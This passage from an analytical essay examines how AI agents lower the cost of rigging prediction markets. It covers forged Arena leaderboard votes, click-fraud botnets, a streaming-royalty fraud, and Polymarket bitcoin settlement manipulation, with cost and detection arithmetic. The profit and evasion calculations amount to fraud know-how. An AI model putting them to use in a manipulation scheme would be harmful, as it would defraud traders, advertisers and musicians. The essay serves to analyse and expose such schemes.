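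Later studies also found that the number of fake votes needed to change a ranking depends mostly on how closely matched the models are. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a smaller set of 100,000 Arena votes. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 fake votes, but those in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had taken part in more contests. In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) developed a method for certifying how many forged votes a lead can withstand. For clearly separated models, the number was about 2,000. When the method assessed every pair at once, it could not certify a lead for one version of GPT-4o over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every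 100,000, can change the order at the top.

These results all come from simulations on old votes, and Castle notes that Arena's current defences change the calculation, so they don't show what rigging the site would cost today. Nine hundred accounts would cost less than a good laptop if Arena required no other effort, so the price of accounts alone seems unlikely to deter a bettor.

### What AI agents change

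Fake accounts were cheap before AI agents, and an agent can't make a SIM card cheaper. Agents save more on skilled labour, which the $440 doesn't include. Huang and colleagues, who are researchers at Google and several universities, had to write programs, work out how many votes they needed and change the plan when something failed. A bettor would have to do that work or pay someone else to do it.

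Suppose a programmer charges $8,000 for two weeks of this work. If accounts cost 26 cents each and are limited to 50 comparisons each, the scheme costs $8,674, 92% of which is the programmer's pay. If an agent can do the same work for a hundredth of the price, the total falls to $754.

In the base example, interference raises the chance of winning from 10% to 60%, so each contract gains 50 cents in value. Leaving punishment aside, a manipulator would have to buy more than about 17,300 contracts to profit with the programmer, but only about 1,500 with the agent.

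Cheap labour also makes the price of accounts matter more. Raising that price from 26 cents to $3 adds $2,466 whether a programmer or an agent does the work. That is 28% of the cost with a programmer, but it more than quadruples the cost with an agent.

It is hard to measure directly how quickly this kind of labour is getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents within 18 months. If the price of a manipulator's programming work fell at the same 13-fold rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two.

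The estimate tracks the price of a fixed level of ability at answering exam questions, which is a different task from running a fraud. Someone who needs the newest model for a difficult job still pays the newest model's price. Someone who wants to recognise the leading models must also buy sample answers from those models, even if others are cheaper. But writing a bot that opens accounts and clicks on things never required advanced programming ability, so the falling price of ordinary ability is probably the right guide for most of the work.

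Comment writing has changed in a similar way. In 2022, a comment cost 450 times as much as a view. Language models can now write comments that suit the post and reply to other accounts. The Cambridge researchers cite a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Fake accounts that chat plausibly are useful to a bettor mainly because they look less like accounts that exist only to vote.

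Tests meant to tell humans from machines already added to the cost of manipulation more than they prevented it. Huang and colleagues include that cost in p, because commercial services solve such puzzles automatically for a fee. An agent that solves them itself saves the fee, but the saving matters only when the scheme needs a great many actions. The phone check, by contrast, tests whether the user has a working number, which an agent has to buy like anybody else.

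Hanson thought the difficulty of recruiting skilled people kept sabotage rare. Capable AI agents remove much of that difficulty. A bettor with such an agent needs no recruits for a scheme made up entirely of clicks, and the agent can reuse the same code the next month.

### Outcomes that software can't reach alone

Software needs only online accounts to produce some of the outcomes people bet on, but many others require equipment, inside access or a person in the right place.

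| What decides the bet | What software can do | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Streams, views, votes or GitHub stars | Produce them directly | Accounts and phone numbers |
| Players in an online game | Run many copies of the game | Computing power and a way past anti-cheat systems |
| App-store rankings | Download and review apps | Devices, established accounts and sometimes payment methods |
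| A journalist's report | Send arguments, offers or threats | A journalist who gives in |
| An organisation's map or database | Change it after breaking in | Otherwise, someone with access |
| A pitch, a speech or a spectator on the field | Nothing directly | The person who does it |

The requirements in the first three rows come from Castle, and the others follow from the cases of Fabian, the Myrnohrad map, Clase, Armstrong and Andrade. Weather sensors could belong in either of the last two rows, depending on whether someone can alter the reading over a network or must warm the thermometer in person.

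Even among online counts, some are much easier to manipulate than others. Castle notes that a ranking at a particular moment is often a better target than an annual total, because the manipulator can concentrate everything before a known deadline and then stop. In a close race, genuine users also supply most of the count. If a song is 20,000 streams short of first place, the bettor has to buy only those 20,000, even if the song already has millions.

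An agent could hire a person for the jobs in the lower rows, but then the scheme would again cost a wage or a bribe. Cheaper software would not have reduced the $10,000 in bribes that bettors allegedly promised for one of Ortiz's pitches.

### Fake comments that few people noticed

Content that is cheap to produce can also achieve very little. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind an Iranian influence campaign (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). According to OpenAI, the operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which appeared to draw little attention.

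The same announcement described a more successful Russian campaign. Its operators ran a front research centre in Latin America with local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and some of the campaign's claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. Both groups used ChatGPT, the Russian one to fake leaked documents. We can't tell from one comparison why the Russian campaign did better, but an office with real staff costs far more than a batch of comments, and the Russian operators still needed one even with ChatGPT.

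The lesson for a bettor depends on whether the scheme has to persuade anyone. Someone who hopes to swing an election, or to get a reporter to change a story, faces the same problem as the Iranian operators, because comments can't persuade people who don't read them. But a fake stream adds one to the total even if nobody is listening, and the buyer would prefer that nobody notice it.

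## Click fraud and the effects of acting many times at once

Click fraud means generating false clicks or views on advertisements to collect or waste advertising money. Advertisers have faced it for about twenty years, so it provides the longest record of what happens when a paid action costs almost nothing to repeat.

### Who earns from a false click

Most search advertisers pay by the click. When someone clicks on an ad, the browser first contacts the search engine's ad server, which records the click and forwards the browser to the advertiser's site. The search engine therefore counts the clicks it bills for. Many of its ads appear on other websites, called publishers, which get a share of the money. The search engine typically keeps 30% and pays the publisher 70%, according to *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014). A publisher can also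 pass the ads on to smaller sites and share its 70% with them.

Suppose an advertiser pays 20 cents for a click that a program made on one of these smaller sites. The split between the intermediary and the small site is hypothetical, because publishers negotiate it privately.

| Party | Role | Gain or loss from the click |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Pays for the click | −20 cents |
| Search engine | Counts the click and sends the bill | +6 cents |
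| Intermediary | Passes ads on to smaller sites | +4 cents |
| Small site | Shows the ad | +10 cents |

Everyone except the advertiser gains from a false click that goes unnoticed. Pearce and colleagues found chains up to 13 domains long, and the search engine often doesn't know that the sites at the far end exist. An intermediary can mix false clicks with genuine ones to make its overall traffic look normal. Some intermediaries do this knowingly, and reputable publishers sometimes pass on false clicks without realising it. A well-known publisher has a reputation to lose, but an obscure one that gets thrown out can rejoin through someone else. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes publishers who buy traffic from the operators of infected computers and resell it, hoping not to get caught.

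Ad networks filter out suspicious clicks before billing and refund others afterwards. In November 2026, Google added a summary to its advertising accounts that shows the estimated savings from filtering and the credits given after billing (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card*). Adegbola (2026), in *Google Ads launches Invalid Traffic Overview Card*, reports that the credits are automatic. Rijo (2026), in *Invalid traffic can wipe out unpaid Google ad revenue, MonetizeMore warns*, reports a vendor's warning that invalid traffic can also cost publishers whatever Google has not yet paid them.

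Networks can also lower the price of clicks from a doubtful source, a practice Pearce and colleagues call smart pricing. It relies on conversions, the results an advertiser wants, such as sales or newsletter sign-ups. In their example, two publishers each send 100 real visitors, ten of whom buy something. One publisher adds 100 false clicks, so its conversion rate is 5% instead of 10%, and the network halves the price of its clicks. That publisher then earns as much from 200 clicks as the honest one earns from 100. If prices adjusted this well in practice, false clicks would add nothing to a publisher's earnings, even if nobody could tell which clicks were false.

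### ZeroAccess and a million clicks a day

ZeroAccess was a botnet, a network of infected computers under one operator's control. The security company Symantec estimated that it included more than 1.9 million machines in August 2013. One of its programs opened a hidden browser window on the owner's computer, found an ad and clicked on it. Another, which Pearce and colleagues named Serpent, waited until the owner clicked on a search result and then sent the browser to an advertiser's site instead. The advertiser got a visit from a real person who had searched for something related and might buy.

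Serpent produced some extra conversions, but not enough to avoid smart pricing. The researchers worked with a large ad network and identified 54 "ad units", or traffic sellers, whose clicks came mainly from ZeroAccess. These ad units had conversion rates as low as a third of those in a random sample, and the network was already paying less for their clicks. Advertisers still paid an estimated 10 to 30 cents per click after the discount.

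Those 54 sellers accounted for more than 100,000 clicks a day. To estimate the whole operation, the researchers doubled that number to allow for suspicious traffic they could not prove was false. They then multiplied it by five to cover other ad networks, because only 367 of the 1,766 ZeroAccess clicks they traced passed through their partner. This gave an estimate of about a million clicks a day, costing advertisers roughly $100,000 a day. The researchers call this a best guess, and they could not tell how much of the money reached the operators.

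A million clicks a day across 1.9 million computers averages about one click per computer every two days. Some computers clicked far more often, but an operator with that many doesn't need any of them to click often enough to stand out.

On 5 December 2013, Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that controlled the clicking. The operators could still reach the infected computers through a separate network, and within hours they sent out the addresses of new servers. The next day they stopped the fraud themselves with an update that contained the words "WHITE FLAG". They resumed in March 2014. Dark Reading's *ZeroAccess Click-Fraud Botnet Back In Action Again* reported a return after six months of inactivity, with the botnet smaller than it had been a couple of years earlier.

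### Methbot and 3ve

Aleksandr Zhukov, who called himself the "king of fraud", used rented servers instead of infected computers. Advertising networks paid his company, Media Methane, to place video ads on websites. According to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, between September 2014 and December 2016 he instead used more than 2,000 servers to load the ads on blank pages and falsely report that the ads were on the sites of some 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times.

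Zhukov hired programmers to build the operation, later known as Methbot. Its programs imitated human viewers by moving a mouse, scrolling, stopping videos midway and appearing to be signed in to Facebook. He also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them in the names of American internet providers, so that servers in Dallas and Amsterdam looked like household computers.

Companies paid more than $7 million for ads that no one saw, and Zhukov kept more than $4.8 million. Police arrested him in Bulgaria in 2018, and a jury in Brooklyn convicted him in 2021. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million.

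Prosecutors had charged him and seven others over Methbot and a second operation, 3ve. They alleged that the two schemes took more than $35 million, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?*.

### How much money advertisers lose

Estimates of Methbot's size differ by a factor of hundreds. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* reported that it could sell between $3 million and $5 million of ads a day. The $7 million in the court case averages about $8,500 a day over the whole scheme. The higher figure may describe what the operation could sell at its peak, while the lower one covers payments that prosecutors could document.

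Figures for the whole industry are little better. Crowell & Moring cite expert estimates that fraud took between $6.5 billion and $65 billion of the $209 billion spent on digital advertising in 2017, or 3% to 31%. The $35 million that prosecutors alleged for Methbot and 3ve together is about half a percent of the lowest annual estimate. Either the courts have seen very little of the fraud, or the estimates are too high, or both.

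Estimates of click fraud vary partly because nobody sees the whole chain of payments and partly because analysts count different things. "Invalid traffic" can include accidental clicks and harmless programs that index the web, and a figure may cover traffic before or after filters and refunds. Many of the published numbers come from companies that sell protection and so have a reason to favour large figures.

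The most recent estimate, Spider Labs' *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026), put the share of fraud at 5.58% in the first half of the year. Dividing the $25.3 billion loss by that rate gives about $453 billion of advertising. The company presumably measured the rate on its own customers' traffic and applied it to everyone else's, and its customers may not be typical. Google's new summary, by contrast, can show an advertiser only the false clicks that Google caught.

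Traffic from AI agents is harder still to measure. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test in which a security company sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 websites. About 65% of the sites let all ten through. The company also counted eight times as many AI requests to login pages as six months earlier. These figures suggest that most sites would do little to stop agents, but they don't measure fraud. Some of the login requests probably came from assistants that people had asked to log in for them.

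Such assistants also make filtering harder, because a program that visits a shop may now be acting for a customer. Blocking every program would therefore lose sales. Smart pricing would still work where advertisers count sales, since a fraudster's agent would have to buy something to look like a customer. But an agent could fake newsletter sign-ups as well as clicks where advertisers count those instead.

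### Michael Smith's four billion streams

The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) gives the best inside account of a large operation, because it quotes many of Smith's emails. Smith, a musician in North Carolina, collected royalties on songs that he played with no one listening.

Smith bought email addresses in bulk and used them to open accounts on streaming services such as Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. The work took so long that he paid people in the United States and abroad to fill in the sign-up forms. He used family plans, which cost less per user, and paid with debit cards in false names. Small programs then played his songs continuously in browser tabs on rented computers.

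In October 2017 he emailed himself an estimate of his earnings. He had 52 cloud accounts, each running 20 fake listeners, and each listener could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams a day. At half a cent per stream, he expected $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year.

His main difficulty was having too few songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to an accomplice in 2019. By then he had started working with the head of an AI music company, who supplied thousands of songs a week and eventually hundreds of thousands in total. Smith gave them invented titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and invented artists such as "Calm Baseball".

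In one month of 2023 his accounts produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, that would be about 13 plays per song per day, too few to make any song look popular enough to be worth investigating.

In this scheme, AI composed the music, simple software played it, and people did the tedious work of opening accounts. That may be changing. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports that fraudsters now also use AI to create and manage the bots. Some businesses openly sell fake streams and advertise that they use AI to invent digital identities.

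Streaming services had weaker reasons to stop Smith than the size of the fraud suggests. They generally pay out a fixed percentage of their revenue and divide it according to each song's share of the streams, so a fake stream takes money from other musicians without raising the service's total payout. Smith was also a paying subscriber. Between 2020 and 2023, he spent about $1.3 million of his royalties on the debit cards, which he used largely to pay for accounts.

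Distributors and at least one streaming service noticed him. A distributor told him in March 2018 that one of his songs showed signs of abuse, and in October it said it would remove all his releases. A streaming service accused him in March 2019. He denied everything and carried on, partly through other distributors. The organisation that collects certain royalties for American songwriters didn't stop paying him until the spring of 2023.

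According to the indictment, he took in more than $10 million, and he once claimed $12 million in an email. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (a figure from the security company Bitdefender). On 6 October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted nearly four years. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, describes this as the first conviction of its kind in the United States. An industry group had told the court that would-be fraudsters see little legal risk.

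### The arithmetic of fifty attempts

Hanson thought sabotage was too uncertain to pay reliably unless a backer recruited many saboteurs. Smith's forecast shows how much of that uncertainty can be removed by using software to repeat an act many times. He could predict his income because it did not depend on any single stream. In June 2019 he reported earning about $110,000 a month, close to the $99,216 he had calculated nearly two years earlier.

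A bettor can't make half a million attempts a day, but fifty would make the overall result fairly predictable. Penalties aside, a $5,000 attempt in the base example loses money 40% of the time. A set of fifty independent attempts, each in a different market, loses money overall about once in 5,500 times and makes an average profit of $250,000.

The bettor would need $350,000, including the stakes, to pay for all fifty attempts at once. If acting costs $500 each time, as it might with an AI agent, the total falls to $125,000. Cheap action therefore makes each attempt more profitable and makes it easier to afford many of them.

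The risk of detection also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that all fifty escape is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one detection is about 92%. How much that matters depends on the consequences of being detected.

| Punishment | Expected profit if acting costs $5,000 | Expected profit if acting costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
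| $100,000 for each attempt detected | $0 | $225,000 |
| $100,000 in total, however many are detected | $158,000 | $383,000 |
| $100,000 for all fifty attempts if any is detected | −$4.4 million | −$4.1 million |

Repeating an offence is most profitable when the punishment doesn't grow with the number of offences. If one detection exposes the rest and the offender is punished for all of them, repetition is ruinous. Making each attempt cheaper barely helps in that case, because it saves only $225,000, compared with an expected penalty of $4.6 million.

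Until 2023, Smith was caught repeatedly but usually lost only some songs or a distributor. He could replace both, so the risk hardly deterred him, and d in the profit condition stayed low. But the eventual prosecution covered seven years of streams at once and took back millions of dollars.

The 92% figure also depends on the detections being independent, which is doubtful when one program makes all fifty attempts. Suppose a platform's filter has a 5% chance of recognising that program, in which case it catches all fifty attempts, and otherwise catches none. The chance of any detection is then only 5%. A manipulator could vary the software, accounts and timing so that a single filter wouldn't stop the whole scheme. But that would give an investigator more separate chances to find one attempt and trace the others through whatever they still share, such as a bank account.

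ZeroAccess shows how small a shared trace can be. Its programs had a flaw that made them look up twelve web addresses whenever they contacted the control servers, and then ignore the answer. Pearce and colleagues registered the six addresses that were still available and began receiving lookups from the infected computers. In four days they recorded 16 million lookups from more than 336,000 small blocks of internet addresses. Clicks from the fraudulent sources also dropped in the same hour that the control servers were seized, which was another clue.

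Even so, the researchers could be confident about only 54 of the about 2,000 suspicious ad units they started with. Many of the others mixed false clicks with real ones or sent too few clicks to judge. Together, the small sources may have sent much more false traffic than the 54. Shared traces help expose an operation as a whole, but they don't identify every part of it.

Speed helps the manipulator as well. Someone who makes fifty attempts one after another gives platforms time to learn from the early ones and block the rest. If agents make all fifty in the same afternoon, they may finish before anyone has understood the first attempt.

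### Why a bet is harder to protect than a click

Online advertising has survived click fraud. Advertisers expect some clicks to be worthless and bid less per click, filters remove many of the false clicks, and refunds return some of the money. A business that buys a million clicks can tolerate some worthless ones because it cares about the average. The losses persist, though, and honest publishers bear part of them when an intermediary's false clicks lower the price of everyone's traffic.

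A bet on who has the number one song depends on a single result, not an average, so if fake streams decide the chart, the contract pays the wrong people in full. Kalshi had already paid out when Spotify removed the streams from Malcolm Todd's song. An ad network can correct its bill weeks later, but a settled bet usually stands, unless the venue delayed payment.

Partial filtering also works better against click fraud than against bettors who inflate a song's streams. Removing 90% of a publisher's false clicks removes 90% of its income from them. Removing 90% of a bettor's false streams might drop the song to second place and leave the bettor with nothing, but if the song still finishes first by even one stream, the bettor collects the full payout.

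The bettor's one disadvantage is that all the streams must go to a single song, where even a stranger may notice the jump. Smith could hide his among hundreds of thousands of songs. By his own figures, his accounts could produce 661,440 streams a day across several services in 2017, more than Spotify removed from Todd's song. He avoided concentrating them because he needed the royalties to continue for years, whereas a bettor needs the song to stay up for only a day.

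## How much money a market lets a manipulator win

A bettor who gets a song to number one can win only the money other traders have risked against it. Every contract the bettor buys needs a seller, and once the cheapest offers are gone, the next seller charges more. Liquidity, which is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price far, therefore limits the profit even when the scheme works.

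### A ceiling on profit

In the base example, the trader bought all 20,000 contracts at 10 cents each. Suppose instead that the price starts at p and rises by λ dollars with each contract, so that N contracts cost p × N + λ × N² ÷ 2. If q is again the chance of winning after the manipulation, the expected profit before other costs is

**(q − p) × N − λ × N² ÷ 2**

The manipulator should keep buying until the next contract costs q, because any contract after that costs more than it is worth. That happens at N = (q − p) ÷ λ, which gives the most that the market lets a manipulator win:

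**largest expected profit before other costs = (q − p)² ÷ (2λ)**

The following table applies this to two markets in which manipulation raises the chance of winning from 10% to 60%.

| | Deep market | Thin market |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise per contract (λ) | $0.00001 | $0.0001 |
| Contracts that raise the price by one cent | 1,000 | 100 |
| Best position | 50,000 contracts | 5,000 contracts |
| Stake, at an average of 35 cents | $17,500 | $1,750 |
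| Expected payout | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| **Largest expected profit before other costs** | **$12,500** | **$1,250** |

With the base example's expected penalty of $5,000, the thin market isn't worth manipulating even if acting is free, but manipulating the deep market is profitable if acting costs less than $7,500.

With the same penalty, a scheme that costs $5,000 needs a market where raising the price by a cent takes at least 800 contracts. If the scheme costs $500, 440 contracts are enough, and if it costs nothing, 400. Cutting the cost below $500 therefore makes little difference, because the penalty already makes up most of the total. Without a penalty, a fall in cost from $5,000 to $500 would reduce the necessary depth from 400 contracts per cent to 40.

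The formula squares the rise in probability, so a manipulator earns very little from a small rise. In the deep market, raising the chance from 10% to 15% earns at most $125, while raising it from 10% to 100% earns at most $40,500.

In the Malcolm Todd case, a $5,000 stake that returned $100,000 would have bought 100,000 contracts at an average of 5 cents. If the price rose steadily from 2.5 to 7.5 cents, the formula implies that the market was twenty times as deep as the deep market in the table. In a market only as deep as that one, a bettor could have earned the same 20-fold return on no more than about $250. Someone certain of the result could have made about $47,500 there, but only by staking about $50,000.

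Some venues also limit how much each trader can hold. The older exchange PredictIt capped positions at $3,500 per market as of 2025, while newer platforms let some customers hold positions worth millions (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026, *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*). In the deep market, $3,500 buys about 18,300 contracts and an expected profit of about $7,500. This is 60% of the largest expected profit for a fifth of the most profitable stake, because the manipulator buys the cheapest contracts first.

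Real prices seldom rise in a straight line. On Manifold, a platform where people mostly bet play money, a program sells the contracts and sets their price so that the number of "yes" shares it holds times the number of "no" shares stays constant (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*). If it holds 900 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares, a "yes" share costs 10 cents. A manipulator who could raise the chance of "yes" to 60% would earn the highest expected profit, $286, by spending about $267 on 922 shares. The simple formula, which assumes a straight line between the same starting and final prices, gives about $230, so it is only a rough guide.

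### Moving bitcoin every five minutes

The best evidence on what manipulators win comes from a type of contract that Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026. Each one pays $1 if bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price, and a new window opens every five minutes, day and night. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a paper by three researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University, examines the 16,073 contracts that traded in the eight weeks to 8 April.

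In the suspected trade, a manipulator buys "up" contracts on Polymarket during the window, then in the last few seconds buys enough bitcoin on a large exchange to lift its price above the starting level. A manipulator who holds "down" contracts sells bitcoin instead.

The settlement price combined data from many exchanges, but manipulating the price on the largest one, Binance, also moves prices on the others, because traders quickly close price gaps. The Binance price was typically within 0.025% of the settlement price.

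In a typical window, about 105,000 contracts changed hands on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin traded on Binance. A manipulator who moves bitcoin's price on Binance to win on Polymarket is moving the larger market, but has to outweigh other traders there for only a few seconds. Bitcoin typically moved by 0.066% over the whole window, so a small push could decide the result.

The researchers could not observe anyone's intentions, so they looked for traces that pushing the price would leave. They measured net order flow, the difference between the amounts traded by eager buyers and eager sellers. Relative to the rest of the window, net order flow in the last ten seconds was 50% larger after the launch than before it.

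The researchers also checked whether the price stayed at its new level, as it should have if news had moved it. About a tenth of the final move reversed within ten seconds. They found no such reversal before the launch.

The pattern was strongest in the windows where pushing the price could most easily change the outcome. In about 6% of the windows, "up" contracts still cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left. The final jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in those windows as in the others, and about a quarter of the price move reversed.

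To estimate the winnings, the researchers classed a contract as manipulated if its final burst of trading, relative to the rest of the same window, was among the largest 10%. More than half of these 1,613 contracts settled between 21:00 and 07:00 UTC, and 44% settled at weekends, when a purchase of a given size moves bitcoin's price further. When the burst went against a side that traders had given at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal contracts.

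That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large burst of trading moves the price whatever its motive, and real news could also overturn a likely result. But news would not explain the reversals. The bursts were also too large to be explained by market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell contracts, buying bitcoin as insurance against losses on contracts they had sold. As the last ten seconds began, market makers on Polymarket together stood to lose only about $1,400 per contract, while the average burst was $1.7 million.

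The most convincing evidence came in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price, and soon set the averaging window to the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as far as before. The reversals and the extra order flow in undecided contracts disappeared. If trading on news had caused them, the change in the settlement rule should not have affected them.

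### What the $8.2 million measures

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate the profit of each wallet, or account. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 on them overall. Only 821 of about 243,000 wallets qualified. Together they won $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts and roughly broke even on the others.

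Choosing wallets by their profits is bound to include some lucky traders, who would also tend to break even elsewhere. After the change to an average price, the researchers applied the same rule to the contracts with the largest bursts in the final minute. It picked out 184 wallets that had won $1.1 million, or about $500 per contract, compared with about $5,100 in the main study. Luck therefore probably explains only a small part of the $8.2 million. Stricter or looser definitions of a manipulator gave estimates from $4.1 million to $10 million.

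The $8.2 million is also a gross figure, before Polymarket's fees and any losses on the bitcoin trades. If manipulators were behind the whole $1.7 million burst in an average manipulated contract, every 0.1% they lost on buying and reselling the bitcoin would cost them $1,700, a third of their winnings.

In a press report, *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, Heid (2026) describes $8.2 million as the manipulators' gross gains and $1.28 million as the net transfer from ordinary traders. The description of the $8.2 million is right, but *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* puts ordinary traders' losses on the same contracts at $7.6 million, with market makers losing the other $0.6 million. Ordinary traders also lose a little on normal contracts, and after subtracting that, their extra loss was about $7.2 million. Heid does not explain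 how the $1.28 million was calculated, and the paper's figures are the better guide.

The winnings were modest, at about $5,100 per contract, especially for a group to share. They added up through repetition, as the researchers identified about 29 manipulated contracts a day. Even so, winnings averaged only about $10,000 per wallet over eight weeks, though one person may have used several wallets.

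### Why fifteen minutes made a difference

Polymarket also had a fifteen-minute contract that settled in the same way. It was the most heavily traded of its type before the five-minute one appeared, so there was plenty of money to win. Yet after allowing for the trading that normally bunches around each quarter-hour, the researchers found that settlement raised net order flow in the last ten seconds by only about 7%, and they found no reversal afterwards.

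Their explanation is that a final push less often changes the outcome over a longer window. Bitcoin usually moves further from its starting price in fifteen minutes than in five, so a push of the same size is less likely to bring it back across that price.

The model treats trading as a series of single buy and sell orders. One extra order at the end can change the result only if the earlier buys and sells were equal or nearly equal in number. Traders who know the asset's true value keep pushing the two totals apart, so a tie becomes less likely as orders accumulate. If these traders place 30% of the orders, the chance of a tie is 15% after ten orders but only 3.5% after thirty.

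This probably isn't the whole explanation. In the model, a manipulator pushes whenever the result is still open, however long the window is. But even the undecided fifteen-minute contracts showed only a modest rise in order flow and no reversal. The fifteen-minute figures come from before the five-minute contract launched, so perhaps people had not yet worked out how to manipulate the contracts. After the launch, reversals were deeper at the quarter-hours, when both contracts settled at once and a single push could win both.

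In the model, manipulation also stops being profitable if it happens too often. A bitcoin dealer who expects manipulation stops treating a late purchase as news and raises the price by less. With the model's illustrative values, a manipulator does best by entering about 4% of contracts, and the profit disappears above about 8%.

### Volume is not depth

A manipulator's profit depends on how much is for sale near the current price. Volume, the usual measure of a market's size, counts everything that has changed hands. If two traders pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth all day, the volume keeps growing, but a third trader can still buy only 1,000.

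Sometimes one person controls both sides of the trade, which is called wash trading. *Polymarket volume inflated by 'artificial' activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025) reports that researchers at Columbia University estimated that wash trading made up an average of 25% of all trading on Polymarket over three years. The researchers looked for groups of wallets that traded often with one another and rarely with anyone else. The estimated share fell from about 60% in December 2024 to 5% in May 2025, then rose to 20% in October. It was 45% in sports markets and 17% in election markets.

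The researchers stress that these are estimates. They suspect customers were trying to qualify for a digital token that Polymarket might give to its most active users. The exchange charged no transaction fees at the time, so trading with oneself cost very little.

Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, said that wash trading adds no liquidity. If depth is proportional to genuine volume, someone who judges a market by its reported volume overestimates the largest possible profit by a third when 25% of the trading is fake. When 60% is fake, the estimate is two and a half times the true figure.

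Depth can also fall when traders expect manipulation. In the last ten seconds of undecided five-minute bitcoin contracts, the amount on offer near the current price was about 64% lower than expected from the pattern in other contracts. By the simple formula, this reduces the largest profit by the same percentage. The suspected manipulators largely avoided the problem by buying steadily throughout the window. Even so, their combined final position in a typical manipulated contract was only about 9,000 contracts.

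### Markets that resist pressure on prices

Depth also affects how easily someone can distort a price without changing the event. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this in 817 markets on Manifold. In each market, they randomly chose whether to bet enough to raise the price by five percentage points, bet enough to lower it by five, or place no bet. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

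Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week. But after 60 days, prices were still higher on average where the researchers had bet "yes" and lower where they had bet "no". A smaller follow-up, in markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

Prices were harder to distort in markets with more traders, more trading and more comments. They were also harder to distort when another platform had a market on the same question, because traders could compare the two prices. Five points is a small change, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a larger one might have looked implausible and faded faster.

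Smart and colleagues similarly found that a wealthy trader with a mistaken view moved the price in a simulated election market in proportion to the trader's share of the money in it. The distortion lasted longer when other traders copied the market price or were slow to learn.

We can learn little from these results about how easily someone could change the outcome. For example, a song doesn't become harder to stream when thousands of people bet on it. The features that protect a price can even help someone who intends to change the result, because traders who think the price is too high will sell, which lets the manipulator buy more contracts cheaply.

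The formula gives the maximum expected profit for a manipulator who buys all at once, and a patient buyer may be able to exceed it. In the deep market, buying 50,000 contracts at once costs an average of 35 cents each, for an expected profit of $12,500. If the manipulator instead buys them in ten batches, and other traders bring the price back to 10 cents after each one, the average price falls to 12.5 cents and the expected profit rises to $23,750.

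A matching market on another platform makes a false price easier to spot, but it also gives someone who can change the event a second place to bet on it.

### Adding up small winnings

A manipulator who can win only a little in each market could still win a lot across many. The thin market in the table allows a profit of up to $1,250 before other costs, which would hardly cover a skilled person's time. But an AI agent could search thousands of markets for ones with cheap contracts, enough depth and a result that software can change. If changing each result costs $500, a hundred thin markets would yield up to $75,000 before any penalties.

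A manipulator also pays less for a given number of contracts by spreading them over several markets. Buying 5,000 contracts in one thin market gives an expected profit of $1,250 before the cost of acting. Buying 500 in each of ten such markets gives $2,375, because the price in each rises by only five cents. But the manipulator then has to act ten times. At $500 a time, that costs $5,000, far more than the profit. At $50 a time, the ten markets leave $1,875, compared with $1,200 from the single market. A manipulator who can act very cheaply therefore has reason to take a little from many markets.

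Total depth still limits the winnings, because an agent can find more markets but can't make anyone sell more contracts in them. If many people run similar agents, they will compete for the same cheap contracts and push up the price. Market makers may also withdraw from types of contract that agents often manipulate.

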